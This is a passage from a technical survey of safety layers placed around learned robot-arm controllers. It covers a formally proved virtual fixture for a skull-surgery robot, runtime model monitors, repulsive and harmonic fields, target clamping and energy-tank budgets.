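The square brackets mean "after every possible run of", so the formula means that if the tool starts on the safe side, it is on the safe side after every run. A run may end at any moment, so the claim covers the whole motion. Because the first step allows any rate of change, the claim also covers both gentle and violent hand movements.

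The proof uses induction over control cycles to show that if the tool is safe at the start of a cycle, it stays safe until the next decision. Within a cycle, the equations have an exact solution that is quadratic in time, so each case becomes a question about real numbers that a computer can settle. The proof software KeYmaeraD checks every step.

### How one wall pushed the tool through another

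The robot's first barrier had slowed the tool in all directions near a plane, so surgeons felt resistance even when they moved away from it. Its designers then wrote a rule that slows only the motion towards the plane. For a tool at distance d from the plane, with velocity v before the correction, the new velocity is

$$v_{new} = v - \left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\right)(v\cdot n)\,n$$

This subtracts nothing at distance D and the whole inward part at the plane. With several planes, the code applies the rule for each in turn.

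Kouskoulas and colleagues first modelled a controller that reacts instantly, and proved it safe for a single plane. The real controller could take up to 18.2 ms to react. A tool moving at the running arm's speed of 0.5 m/s covers 9 mm in that time, so it could cross a 5 mm slow zone before the code detected it. The researchers fixed this by making the code predict the tool's path over the next cycle and slow the tool in advance.

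The proof of that version succeeded for one plane but failed for several planes when they met at an acute angle. The failed case corresponded to a real way for the tool to leave the allowed region. The designers had noticed that the calculation behaved oddly at such corners, but they weren't sure whether it mattered in practice.

Suppose the tool is in the corner where a floor and a slanted wall meet at 60°. The surgeon commands a velocity of 100 mm/s downwards and 20 mm/s towards the corner. This motion would take the tool into the floor but away from the wall, which leans over the tool.

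The code deals with the floor first and removes the downward part of the velocity. The remaining 20 mm/s towards the corner now leads into the wall. The code then removes the part that points into the wall, which amounts to pushing the tool away from the wall at right angles. Each correction is right for its own plane, but because the wall leans over the floor, the second pushes the tool partly downwards, and it goes through the floor at 8.7 mm/s.

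### One brake for all the walls

The redesign goes back to slowing the tool in all directions at once. The code multiplies the whole velocity by a factor k between 0 and 1. If d₀ is the tool's distance from a plane and s is the furthest it would travel towards that plane in the coming cycle, the factor comes to

$$k = \min\left(1, \frac{d_0}{s}\right)$$

Kouskoulas and colleagues use seven cases to find the factor. The case depends on whether the tool is approaching the plane, whether it will turn back before the cycle ends, and when it comes closest. A tool that is 5 mm from the plane and would travel 9 mm gets a factor of 0.55, so it just reaches the plane.

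The code calculates a factor for every plane and uses the smallest. This removes the problem in the corner, because a smaller factor shortens the tool's path without turning it. If a path stays on the safe side of a plane, a shortened version from the same starting point does too, so slowing the tool for one plane can't push it through another.

A separate rule gradually slows the tool inside the slow zone so that the surgeon can feel it approaching the plane. The code applies this rule only when the tool is moving mainly towards the plane, so the surgeon can still pull it away freely.

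The final theorem covers any number of flat planes, at any position and angle, in three dimensions. An ordinary proof for three planes would have to be redone for four, so the researchers used an extended logic in which a single claim can cover a whole list of planes. The proof has 140 main cases and 156,024 steps. A person wrote the script that guides it, and a laptop checks the proof in 70 minutes.

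The single brake can also stop sideways motion. At a plane, d₀ is zero, so any inward push makes k zero and stops the tool completely. A surgeon who feels the tool stick can steer slightly outwards, but a learned policy that keeps pushing inwards will leave the arm stuck.

### Putting a learned policy in the surgeon's place

The proof holds for any input force and doesn't model the surgeon who applies it. It therefore also holds when a neural network supplies the force, and retraining the network doesn't affect the proof.

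In one respect, the proof is easier to apply to a network than to a hand. The code requires the force's rate of change over the coming cycle, which the model assumes is constant and known. A hand may jerk halfway through the cycle, so its rate can't be known in advance. A network's command is a number in software, so the barrier can read it once per cycle and hold it. A jump between two action chunks is then harmless, because the argument for each cycle depends only on where the tool is when the cycle starts.

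The model of the motion is a bigger obstacle. The skull robot's velocity is proportional to the force on the tool, so in the equations the tool has no mass and can stop at once. The arm in the running example weighs 4 kg, and its motors need 6.25 mm to stop it from 0.5 m/s. With a 1 ms tick and a very thin slow zone, the proved algorithm would let the arm approach at that speed until it was half a millimetre from the boundary, and only then command a stop. The arm would end up about 6 mm inside the forbidden region. This would not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the tool can stop at once.

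A wider slow zone largely solves this. If the permitted speed falls in proportion to the remaining distance, the arm brakes hardest at the zone's outer edge, where its deceleration is V²/D for an approach speed V and a zone of width D. The motors can slow the arm by at most 80/4 = 20 m/s², so the zone must be at least 12.5 mm wide. But the theorem holds for every positive D, including widths far too small for this arm. To get a guarantee, an engineer would have to add the mass and the motor limit to the model and prove the theorem again.

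The geometry is also idealised. Flat planes can only enclose a convex volume, one without dents or obstacles inside it. Real anatomy is rarely that simple, so *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots* (2020) builds boundaries from detailed surface meshes, which the 2013 proof doesn't cover. The proof also protects only the tip of the tool, not its shaft or the arm's elbow.

Kouskoulas and colleagues suggest getting around this by swapping planes during the motion. The code can drop a plane at any time, and it can add one at the start of a cycle if the tool is already on the new plane's safe side. To keep an arm away from a ball, for example, the code could place a plane against the ball at the point nearest the tool and replace it every cycle. They left the proof of more complicated boundaries to future work.

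The theorem also assumes that the tool's measured position is exact, so it doesn't account for registration error. It covers the algorithm, not the program that runs on the robot. *Towards Zero Defect Surgical Robot Systems* reports that some of the same researchers had separately proved that the robot's software passes data between its parts without corrupting it. A complete guarantee would need many such proofs. In Medical Xpress (2013), Platzer and Kouskoulas suggested that proofs like theirs could change how regulators evaluate new devices.

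### Checking the model while the robot runs

If a guarantee depends on a model, the robot can at least check whether it is behaving like the model. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced ModelPlex, a method for doing this, in 2014. It starts from a hybrid program that has already been proved safe and derives a formula that compares two successive sets of measurements. The formula is true only if some run of the program leads from the first set to the second. The derivation is itself a proof, so the choice of what to check doesn't depend on an engineer's guess.

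For the skull robot, such a monitor would check that the next decision came within ε, that the code chose a permitted factor k, and that the tool moved as far as the equations predict. As long as every check succeeds, the proof covers the measured motion. When a check fails, the robot switches to a fallback action, such as braking.

ModelPlex can also check a decision before the motors act on it. This version suits learned policies because the check doesn't depend on how the decision was made. The network outputs a command, the monitor tests it against the proved program, and the fallback replaces any command that fails the test. In the terms used here, the monitor and its fallback form a command filter.

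A monitor built from the massless model would go off the first time the 4 kg arm sped up, because the arm's mass keeps it from reaching its commanded speed at once. That alarm would be useful in open space but too late near the boundary, since the arm still needs 6.25 mm to stop. The fallback action therefore needs its own proof and enough room to work. Because real sensors are noisy, the monitor also has to tolerate small deviations, and the safety margin has to cover them.

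A monitor can only compare measurements with each other and with the model. If someone knocks a tracker during an operation, the measured position jumps and the check fails. But if the registration was 5 mm out from the start, every later measurement is consistent with the model, and the monitor raises no alarm while the tool cuts in the wrong place. Measuring the bone directly with callipers would reveal the error.

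### Surgical robots that learn

Researchers have begun to train surgical robots to avoid forbidden regions by themselves. Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*, simulated a tool that a human and a learned policy push at the same time. The tool had to follow a straight path, go around a rigid obstacle and return to the path. No fixed barrier stopped the tool, and a collision didn't end the run.

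They compared three training methods. Two standard ones, MADDPG and rMAPPO, subtract penalties from the reward when the tool gets too close to the obstacle, so a policy can trade safety for progress. The third, which they call the epigraph route, keeps the two apart. It looks for the lowest task cost z that a policy can achieve while its predicted worst violation stays at or below zero:

$$\min z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max\{J_{safety},\ J_{perf} - z\} \le 0$$

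J_safety is the predicted violation, and J_perf is the penalty for doing the task badly. Trained networks make the prediction, so the constraint is only as reliable as those networks.

During training, a simulated partner stood in for the human. This partner was either a second network that learned alongside the robot or a fixed spring and damper. Two real operators later used a haptic device to steer the tool past the sphere, in a total of 60 runs. The table gives the share of time steps in which the tool was in collision. The cube row comes from policies trained with a learned partner, and the other rows come from policies trained with the fixed one.

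| Test | MADDPG | rMAPPO | Epigraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, simulated partner | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sphere, real operators | 1.9% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Cube, after training on the sphere | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Perforated cone, simulated partner | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |

In the first two rows, which cover the same task, none of the three methods hit the sphere with the simulated partner, but two did with real people at the controls. The lack of collisions in simulation therefore depended on who was pushing. A proof over all inputs rules out that kind of dependence.

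The epigraph policies never collided, but they took wide detours. On the cone, they strayed about 26 mm from the path on average, compared with 8 mm for rMAPPO, and no method got within the required 10 mm of the goal. MADDPG's zeros in the last two rows are less impressive because it often stopped well short of the goal.

Training with a learned partner also taught the robot habits that didn't suit people. The rMAPPO policy trained this way worked against the real operators in 99.7% of the time steps in which both were pushing noticeably. Zhang and colleagues describe their collision rates as empirical results, not formal guarantees, and propose adding a separate safety filter next.

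No published surgical trial appears to have put a fixed boundary around a learned policy that operates on its own. The closest work does not use learned policies. *Towards Safe Robotic Surgical Systems* proves that a controller keeps a tool within a permitted distance of a beating heart, and a student project, *Safety in Automated Surgery with the da Vinci Robot*, put hand-built barriers around automated motions on a real surgical robot. In *Safe and effective use of active robotics for total knee arthroplasty*, Stulberg, Zadzilka and colleagues followed 115 patients whose knee bones a robot had milled automatically. That robot carries out a surgical plan, so a surgeon can inspect the intended cuts before it starts, but nobody can inspect a learned policy's commands in advance.

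## Repulsive fields over policies that output forces

A repulsive field pushes on the arm as it approaches the forbidden region, and pushes harder as the gap closes, whereas a spring wall pushes back only once the arm is inside. If a learned policy outputs forces, the field can add its force to the policy's. This would be the most direct test of whether a barrier that applies force can stop a learned policy from driving the arm into the forbidden region.

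### Pushing before contact

Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, set out the method, which he called an artificial potential field. The robot moves as if its goal attracted it and every obstacle repelled it. Near an obstacle, the software assigns the robot an imaginary potential energy:

$$U_{rep} = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\eta\left(\dfrac{1}{\rho} - \dfrac{1}{\rho_0}\right)^2 & \rho \le \rho_0 \\ 0 & \rho > \rho_0 \end{cases}$$

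Here ρ is the distance to the obstacle's surface, ρ₀ is the range of the field, and η sets its strength. The force is the downhill slope of this energy. It points directly away from the obstacle and has the size

$$F_{rep} = \frac{\eta}{\rho^2}\left(\frac{1}{\rho} - \frac{1}{\rho_0}\right)$$

The repulsive force is zero at the edge of the field and grows without limit towards the surface, so in theory no finite force can push the robot through.

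Khatib ran the method at 225 updates a second on a PUMA 560 arm with a camera. He applied the force to whichever point of each link was nearest the obstacle, so the field could protect the elbow as well as the tool. He noted that the field's range has to suit the robot's speed and braking ability.

A repulsive field can fail to stop an arm at the boundary, even though its formula gives an infinite force there, because the motors can produce only a limited force. In the running example, suppose the field has a range of 50 mm and a strength of 0.001 N·m³, and the 4 kg arm enters it at 0.5 m/s while the policy pushes with its full 40 N. At 17.6 mm from the boundary, the motors reach their 80 N limit and the field can't slow the arm any harder. The arm stops 3.6 mm short of the boundary. With half the field strength, it goes 2 mm past. Beyond the boundary, the distance becomes negative and so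 does the force, so without a separate rule for that case the field would push the arm further in.

The stronger field also makes part of the workspace unusable. After the arm has stopped, the field pushes it back to where repulsion and the policy's force balance, about 24 mm from the boundary, and the policy doesn't have enough force to work any closer. Because the field stiffens as the arm nears the boundary, it also needs more physical damping than a soft wall. At the point where the motors saturate, it is as stiff as a 24,000 N/m spring, which requires 12 N·s/m of damping at a 1 ms tick under the rule for sampled walls.

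### Where the forces cancel

Suppose the goal attracts the robot like a spring of stiffness k, and an obstacle lies directly in between. The robot stops at the point where

$$k D = \frac{\eta}{\rho^2}\left(\frac{1}{\rho} - \frac{1}{\rho_0}\right)$$

with D the distance still to go. In front of a single round obstacle, this balance is unstable, because a small sideways nudge turns the repulsion outwards and the robot slips past. In front of a flat wall, the repulsion has no sideways part, and the goal's attraction pulls the robot back to the same spot after every nudge. Such a spot is a local minimum of the potential.

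Two round obstacles can also make one. Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields*, simulated a point robot that had to pass two obstacles on its way to a goal. With a field range of 1 m or 0.25 m it arrived, with 0.5 m it got stuck, and with 0.1 m it began to oscillate. So a longer range isn't reliably safer or worse, and an engineer has to find a good value by trial. (They also proved that potential fields are a special case of control barrier functions.)

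A robot stuck in a local minimum hasn't hit anything, so the failure is tolerable for a safety layer, but the robot still fails its task. Khatib acknowledged the problem and wanted a slower planner to supply intermediate goals that lead around the minimum. With a learned controller, the policy would have to do this, though it was probably never trained with a repulsive field.

### Fields without hollows

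Some fields have no local minima to get stuck in. Connolly, Burns and Weiss (1990), in *Path Planning Using Laplace's Equation*, built them from harmonic functions, which satisfy

$$\frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial x^2} + \frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial y^2} = 0$$

The two terms measure how the surface curves in each direction. A hollow curves upwards in every direction, which would make the sum positive. The equation requires the sum to be zero, so an upward curve in one direction comes with an equal downward curve in the other. Any level spot in the interior is therefore a saddle, like a mountain pass, and the robot can leave it downhill.

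The same fact is easier to see on a grid, where a computer solves the equation by fixing φ at 1 on the obstacles and 0 at the goal, then repeatedly replacing the value in every other cell with the average of its four neighbours. Once the values settle, each of these cells equals the average of its neighbours, so it can't be lower than all of them.

To get this property, the software has to solve for all the boundaries together, and again whenever something moves. Connolly and colleagues showed that if it instead adds together separate harmonic fields for each obstacle and the goal, a strong enough goal can "wash over" a line-shaped obstacle and pull the robot through it. In 1990, solving for a maze on a 55 by 44 grid took 74 seconds. Far from the goal, the values differ so little that rounding to 64-bit floating-point numbers left flat patches where the robot had no direction to follow.

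The guarantee of no local minima also applies only when the robot follows the harmonic field to the field's own goal. If a learned policy adds its own force, the combined field is generally no longer harmonic, and there can again be points where the two forces cancel.

### A harmonic field over a reinforcement-learned policy

The published experiment closest to a force barrier around a network that outputs forces is in *Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, by Marlow Fawn and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University.

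The policy learned to move a virtual cube across a plane to randomly chosen goals. It was trained with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in a simulation without obstacles or a robot. It observed the cube's position and velocity and output a force in the plane. The reward at each step was the negative distance to the goal minus 0.01, with a bonus for arriving and a penalty for leaving the area. Because the policy outputs forces on the cube, any arm that can hold the cube rigidly can carry out its commands.

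The safety rules are written in a small part of signal temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "between these two times, stay out of this box". The software marks the forbidden cells on a grid, sets the field V to 1 there and to 0 at the goal, and solves Laplace's equation in the remaining cells. If an obstacle covers the goal, the obstacle takes priority and the goal becomes unreachable.

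At run time, the code multiplies the policy's force by a constant to get a velocity u. It then checks whether that velocity would take the arm down the field fast enough:

$$\nabla V \cdot u \le -kV$$

If so, the command passes unchanged. If not, the code replaces it with the nearest velocity that satisfies the condition:

$$u^* = u - \frac{\nabla V \cdot u + kV}{\lVert \nabla V \rVert^2}\,\nabla V$$

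So the field overrides the policy's command instead of adding a competing force. This makes it a command filter, although forces and repulsive fields both suggest a resisting layer.

The safety argument is short. Under the condition, V shrinks at least as fast as an exponential decay:

$$V(t) \le V(0)\,e^{-kt}$$

The argument that the arm never reaches an obstacle doesn't involve the network. The arm starts with V below 1, V only falls, and V equals 1 at every obstacle.

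But the condition requires much more than avoiding obstacles, because the arm must make progress towards the field's goal at every moment, even in open space. If the policy commands a stop, the command fails the check and the filter moves the arm anyway. The policy also can't back up before trying again. In effect, the field determines the arm's destination, which a plain barrier should leave to the policy.

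The harmonic field is flat at its saddles, although the paper describes it as never flat in safe regions. At a saddle, no velocity satisfies the condition. Near one, the required speed is at least kV divided by the slope. With k at 1 per second, V at 0.9 and a slope of 0.1 per metre, the filter would require 9 m/s, far beyond what a robot arm should do near obstacles. A speed limit would prevent this but would break the condition the proof relies on.

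The proof also treats the arm as a point that reaches its commanded velocity instantly, as the model of the skull-surgery robot does. In the real loop, the code turns the velocity into a new position target, and a separate controller pulls the arm towards it. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the 6.25 mm that the moving arm needs to stop. It also assumes continuous checking, while the real filter acts in steps and interpolates its gradient between grid cells. It doesn't cover the arm's elbow either, because the field covers only the gripper's position in a plane.

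Fawn and Scheutz tried the method in RoboSuite, a robot simulator, with an arm that had to cross a table with obstacles on it. They describe the initial trials as successful but give no number of runs, collision rate or closest distance, and leave quantitative evaluation to future work. They did not test the method on hardware. The experiment shows that the parts work together without retraining the policy. It adds little evidence that the arm stays out of the forbidden region beyond the proof, which rests on assumptions a real arm would violate.

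### When the policy commands a position

Most large policies output positions or displacements instead of forces, so a resisting wall has to work against the impedance controller's pull.

Take a controller stiffness of 400 N/m, the usual 2,000 N/m wall, and a target 100 mm past the boundary. At rest, the two springs balance:

$$400\,(0.1 - x) = 2{,}000\,x \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{40}{2{,}400} = 16.7\ \text{mm}$$

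For a target at depth d, the arm settles at depth d/6. If the target moves to 600 mm, the arm settles 100 mm inside the region. The wall sets no maximum penetration depth because it does not limit where the network puts its target.

The remedy is to limit something before the two springs meet. The table compares three ways to do it, with the arm at rest.

| Target past boundary | No limit | Pull capped at 40 N | Target kept within 25 mm of the arm | Target clamped to the boundary |
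|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm | 16.7 mm | 16.7 mm | 5 mm | 0 mm |
| 300 mm | 50 mm | 20 mm | 5 mm | 0 mm |
| 600 mm | 100 mm | 20 mm | 5 mm | 0 mm |

The 40 N cap on the pull is the one the running example has assumed all along.

*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training real robots by reinforcement learning, used the approach in the fourth column. The policy sends a target ten times a second. The controller runs a thousand times a second, each time limiting the target to within a distance Δ of the arm's current position. In free space, the limited target advances as the arm follows it, so the arm still reaches the policy's target. When a hard surface stops the arm, the limited target also stops, and the force stops growing.

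They considered limiting the policy's own steps instead, but a fragile circuit board may tolerate a Δ of only micrometres, and a policy confined to such steps would take far too long to learn. With 100 controller ticks per policy step, the fast loop can enforce the small limit without slowing free motion much. They give the resulting bound on the force as

$$|F| \le k_p\Delta + 2k_d\Delta f$$

where k_p and k_d are the controller's stiffness and damping and f is its frequency. The first term is the spring. The second allows for the worst case, in which the error flips from one extreme to the other within a tick. For the running arm, with Δ at 25 mm and 80 N·s/m of damping, the spring contributes 10 N and the worst case 4,000 N. The bound is far too loose to be useful at these settings, so a guarantee needs a cap on the total force after the controller has computed it.

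Luo and colleagues tested the limit by commanding a Franka arm into a hard surface, and the logged target stayed close to the arm. They call the method crucial for learning tasks with contact. Their trained policies succeeded in all 100 trials on each task, so the limit evidently didn't prevent useful work. The limit needs no map of the surroundings, but without one it doesn't keep the arm out of any particular area.

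Clamping the target to the boundary does need a map, and gives the best result at rest. The code removes only the part of the target that lies past the boundary, so the arm can still slide along it. Haptic software has long used a similar idea. In *Haptic Display for Human Interaction* (Ruspini and Khatib, 2001), a proxy point follows the user's finger but slides along any surface in its way. Clamping doesn't remove the arm's momentum, though. Without damping, an arm that reaches the boundary at 0.5 m/s travels about 20 mm past it before the two springs stop it, so the clamp has to sit some way outside the region.

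### Softer springs and a limited pull

An engineer can also make the controller's spring softer. Zhang, Larby and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual model control for compliant reaching under uncertainties*, controlled a humanoid robot's arm entirely with imaginary springs and dampers. One spring pulled the hand to its goal with a stiffness of 15 or 45 N/m. Others pushed it away from obstacles and stiffened as it came closer:

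| Distance to obstacle | Stiffness of the repulsive spring |
|---|---|
| 20 cm or more | 0 N/m |
| 10 cm | 2 N/m |
| 5 cm | 20 N/m |
| at the surface | 250 N/m |

When a person grabbed the robot's hand halfway to its goal, the hand pushed with at most 4.53 N. Under a conventional position controller, the same robot pushed with up to 35.77 N. In another test, the hand ran into an acrylic plate that wasn't represented in the software, stayed there for about half a second, then slid along the plate and went on to its goal.

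The soft spring couldn't overcome friction, so the hand stopped about 5 cm from its target. The hand also lingered near a local minimum when two obstacles overlapped. The researchers entered the obstacles' positions manually and did not use a learned policy.

These repulsive springs would not contain the policy in the running example, which pushes with 40 N. Their force is stiffness times length, but the paper does not make entirely clear where the length is measured from. If it is measured from the nearest point on the obstacle, the force peaks at 3.4 N and falls back to zero at the surface. If it is measured from the centre of the 10 cm cylinder in the experiment, the force reaches about 12.5 N. The springs suited a robot whose own pull was only a few newtons.

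A soft spring alone doesn't limit the pull either, since a 45 N/m spring still pulls with 45 N towards a target a metre away. Zhang and colleagues describe a design that does limit it, in which a virtual cart moves towards the goal under a constant force and a spring ties the hand to the cart. If something blocks the hand, the cart stops too, and the steady force on the obstacle can't exceed the force on the cart. The same cart could connect a learned policy to its arm, with the policy choosing the direction and ordinary code setting the size of the force.

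For some tasks, the arm has to touch the surface and the danger is pressing too hard. *Diffusion-based Virtual Fixtures* (Bilaloglu, Löw and Calinon, 2024) sets a contact force for each part of an object. A camera on the robot records the surface as a point cloud, and an expert or a vision system marks a few regions and assigns each a force. The method then solves Laplace's equation to compute the forces everywhere else. It measures distance along the surface, so two points on opposite sides of a thin fold don't influence each other as if they were close.

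Harmonic functions have no interior peaks or hollows, so the software never fills in a force above the highest one the expert chose, which is useful for a safety limit. Whether the robot actually stays within that limit depends on its force controller. Bilaloglu and colleagues tested the idea only in simulation, on a scanned model of a rabbit. A second simulation guided points across the surface to a target and around forbidden patches. They mention learned controllers as a reason for such fixtures but didn't connect one to theirs.

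### How few direct trials there are

Nobody seems to have published a trial that puts a classic virtual fixture, a wall or field that pushes back, around an imitation-learned policy and measures the policy's progress on its task. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) calls safety a nascent topic in imitation learning, where researchers mostly measure how often a policy completes its task. Fixture research is active, but it tends to focus on learning the fixtures rather than placing them around learned policies. For instance, *Learning Geometry-Aware Virtual Fixtures From Sparse Demonstrations* (2026) learns a fixture from examples.

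The most closely related methods are geometric fabrics, which, like potential fields, shape a robot's motion with an artificial landscape. Most of a fabric's obstacle avoidance bends the robot's path independently of its speed, and a repulsive force acts only when a collision is imminent. In *Geometric Fabrics* (2021), such a controller, used without a learned policy, greatly reduced collisions but did not eliminate them. The robot was in collision for 0.4% of time steps, compared with 8.18% for an older reactive method, and reached 16 of 19 targets instead of 11.

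In *DextrAH-RGB* (2024), a neural network controls an arm and a many-fingered hand by issuing targets that act as forces on a fabric. The fabric pushes objects apart when they are about to collide, which makes it the nearest thing to a repulsive field underneath a trained network. *WeaveRL* (2026) builds the fabric from a reconstruction of the scene, so the network has to learn only the task, not how to avoid collisions. Training succeeded less often on tasks with little or no clutter, perhaps because the designers had tuned the fabric for large obstacles such as shelves. Both networks were designed to act through the fabric, so neither paper tests a barrier added afterwards to a policy trained without one.

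Other researchers use the field to train the policy. In *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance*, Ikeshima, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026) gave a network the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle and, in some versions, rewarded it for moving the arm as a potential field would. The trained arm avoided moving obstacles on real hardware, with or without that reward. No repulsive field acts on the arm after training, so collision avoidance depends on the network. They also cite a method in which a network adjusts the field's strength while the robot runs. That field doesn't bound the policy, because the policy can weaken it.

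Overriding a learned policy can put the robot in situations it wasn't trained on, a problem these designs avoid by training the network with its surroundings in view. *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies* (2026) placed moving obstacles in the way of the VLA π0.5 in simulation. One method it compared, action projection, corrects the network's output directly. In one example, this avoided the collision but left the robot in a position unlike any in its training, and the episode ran out of time. A repulsive field would probably have the same effect, since it also moves the arm to positions absent from the demonstrations.

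## Energy budgets around reinforcement-learned policies

Unlike walls and repulsive fields, which depend on an accurate map of the forbidden region, an energy tank needs no map. It tracks how much more energy the controller may put into the robot, and when none is left, ordinary code cuts or limits the policy's command. The code needs only the motor torques and joint angles, so it works just as well in an unfamiliar room. However, it doesn't restrict where the arm goes.

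### Keeping the account

A motor delivers power equal to its torque times the speed of its joint. The controller sets the torque τ at the start of a servo tick and holds it for the tick's length T, so the energy that the motor puts in during tick k is

$$\int_{kT}^{(k+1)T} \tau_k\,\dot q\,dt = \tau_k\,(q_{k+1} - q_k)$$

where q is the joint angle. The energy is the torque times the change in angle, however unevenly the joint moved in between. For an arm with several joints, the code adds up these products. The result is exact for a tick of any length, provided that the motor really holds its torque and the position sensor sits at the motor. The code also doesn't need a velocity estimate, which caused the force spikes in the virtual wall.

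Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, built a tank for reinforcement-learned policies on this sum. If e is the balance of the account and w is the torque that the policy asks for, the balance changes by

$$e_{k+1} = e_k - w_k \cdot (q_{k+1} - q_k)$$

As long as the balance is above a small reserve, the motors receive w. Below the reserve, they receive zero.

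This makes the robot passive, meaning that it never gives out more energy than it has stored or received. In one tick, the arm's mechanical energy E rises by the motors' work, falls by the friction loss, and changes by whatever work the surroundings do on the arm. The balance falls by the motors' work. When the two are added, the motors' work cancels:

$$(E + e)_{k+1} - (E + e)_k = W_{outside} - W_{friction} \le W_{outside}$$

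The total energy of the arm and its account can therefore increase only when energy enters from outside. The derivation does not restrict w, so it holds for commands from any source, including a neural network.

When a motor brakes its joint, the product of torque and movement is negative, so the formula adds energy back to the budget. Zanella and colleagues didn't add it back, because many machines can't recover braking energy. If braking did restore the budget, the 4 kg arm of the running example could swing back and forth at 0.5 m/s indefinitely on 0.5 J. Under their rule, every new start uses another 0.5 J, so the remaining budget only falls and has to last for the whole task.

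Like the virtual wall, the energy budget should be checked in the servo loop. The code can calculate the energy used in a tick only after the tick ends, so the arm can exceed its budget during the last one. Suppose the arm starts from rest with a budget of 0.5 J and the policy pushes with its full 40 N. If the code checks the budget every 1 ms, it cuts the policy off after 50 ms, when the arm is moving at 0.5 m/s. If it checks only every 20 ms, it cuts the policy off after 60 ms, when the arm has used 0.72 J and is moving at 0.6 m/s.

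### When the balance reaches zero

Cutting the torque to zero would leave the arm coasting at 0.5 m/s until friction or an obstacle stopped it. The policy couldn't brake, because the cut removes its braking torque too. If the torque that holds the arm up against gravity is subject to the same energy budget, the arm would also fall.

A gentler rule reduces the command before the money runs out. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) multiplies the policy's command by a factor γ between 0 and 1 that satisfies

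$$\gamma \le \min\left(\frac{P_{max}}{p},\ \frac{e}{pT}\right)$$

Here p is the magnitude of the power the command would deliver at the arm's present velocity. The first term limits the power to P_max, and the second keeps the next tick from using more energy than the account holds. If the arm moves at 0.4 m/s and the policy commands a 40 N push, p is 16 W, so a 10 W limit reduces the push to 25 N.

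The formula uses the absolute value of the power, so it treats braking like pushing. Braking with 80 N at 0.5 m/s counts as 40 W, so a 10 W limit would at first allow only 20 N. The permitted force grows as the arm slows, but the arm still needs about 17 mm to stop instead of 6.25 mm. Braking commands therefore have to bypass the tank so that the full braking force is available when it is needed.

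### A budget from a hundred episodes

Zanella and colleagues seem to have been the first to present the energy tank as a wrapper for any trained policy. The derivation doesn't depend on how the policy works, so an engineer can put the tank between a finished network and the motors without changing the network's weights. The only number the engineer has to choose is the tank's initial energy.

Engineers use measurements to choose how much energy the tank starts with. The task energy is the smallest starting amount that lets the robot finish the task without being cut off. To estimate it, they run the policy without the tank for a number of episodes, record the energy used in each, and take the largest figure. The tank should start with slightly more than that.

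They tested a downloaded, trained policy on a simulated seven-joint arm opening a door. They measured the task energy over 100 episodes, then added an external force field strong enough to make the policy exceed its energy budget. The policy's energy use had no bound without the tank but stopped at the budget with it. They plotted energy rather than contact forces or damage to the door, so the test confirms that the energy accounting works but not that the robot became less dangerous.

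A budget of this kind can also serve as an alarm, because if normal episodes rarely exhaust it, running out is a sign that something unusual has happened. There will still be some false alarms. If episodes vary at random, the next one has a 1 in 101 chance of using more energy than any of the previous hundred, so a budget set at their maximum would interrupt about 1% of normal runs.

An engineer who wants fewer interruptions will be tempted to raise the tank's initial energy budget. The passivity proof still holds, because it allows any finite budget, even a million joules. But the tank passes every command unchanged until it is empty, so a robot with a very large budget is formally passive and can still do as much harm as it could without the tank. Zanella and colleagues criticise tank designs for this, calling the tank in such cases a trick for proving passivity.

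Even an accurate energy budget can be large. *Energy-Regularized Imitation Learning for Force- and Work-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trains a network to predict the mechanical work of single actions in twelve simulated household tasks. Its reported errors imply an average of about 11 J per action for pushing buttons, 30 J for closing a jar and 61 J for turning a tap. The arm in our running example would reach 2.4 m/s if it converted even the 11 J to kinetic energy. A robot that uses its budget gradually for useful work may be harmless, but the energy tank would also allow it to use the whole budget in one swing.

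Limiting power as well as total energy makes such a swing much slower. At 40 N, the example arm goes from rest to 0.5 m/s in 50 ms and 12.5 mm. With motor power limited to 0.5 W, reaching the same speed would take 1 s and 33 cm of travel, which leaves time for another layer to detect the fault.

### Training inside the budget

The tank can also be used while the policy learns. This is useful on a real robot because early exploration is close to random and could otherwise put a lot of energy into the machine.

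An energy budget creates a problem for reinforcement learning because most of its algorithms assume that the current observation contains everything relevant to what happens next. The remaining budget depends on everything the robot has done since the start of the episode, and it determines when the motors cut out. If the policy's observations don't include the remaining budget, the same torque in the same position will sometimes work and sometimes fail.

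Zanella and colleagues propose either adding the tank's remaining energy to the policy's observations or ending the episode when the tank is empty. They used the second method, which requires that the reward never be negative. If every step is penalized, the best strategy may be to drain the tank and end the episode early.

In one experiment, two policies learned to swing up a simulated pendulum and hold it upright, one with an energy tank and one without, each with five random seeds. The tank's initial energy equaled the task energy of the policy trained without one. Both policies reached the same score and final accuracy, but the policy without the tank used up to almost 50 times as much energy during training. The policy with the tank took longer to learn because the tank ended episodes early, which disturbed exploration, but its final motion was smoother and used less energy. A pendulum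 has one joint and touches nothing, so the result may not carry over to an arm that works in contact.

### Paying for stiffness

Many policies for contact tasks never command a torque. They move the target of an impedance controller and, in some designs, also choose how stiff its virtual spring should be. Changing the stiffness can add energy without any movement at all. If the spring is stretched by x when its stiffness rises from K₁ to K₂, the energy stored in it jumps by

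$$\tfrac{1}{2}(K_2 - K_1)\,x^2$$

Raising the controller's stiffness from 300 to 1,000 N/m at a stretch of 5 cm adds 0.875 J of stored energy, more than the kinetic energy of the arm in the running example at 0.5 m/s. An energy tank for a controller that varies its stiffness subtracts this added energy from its budget.

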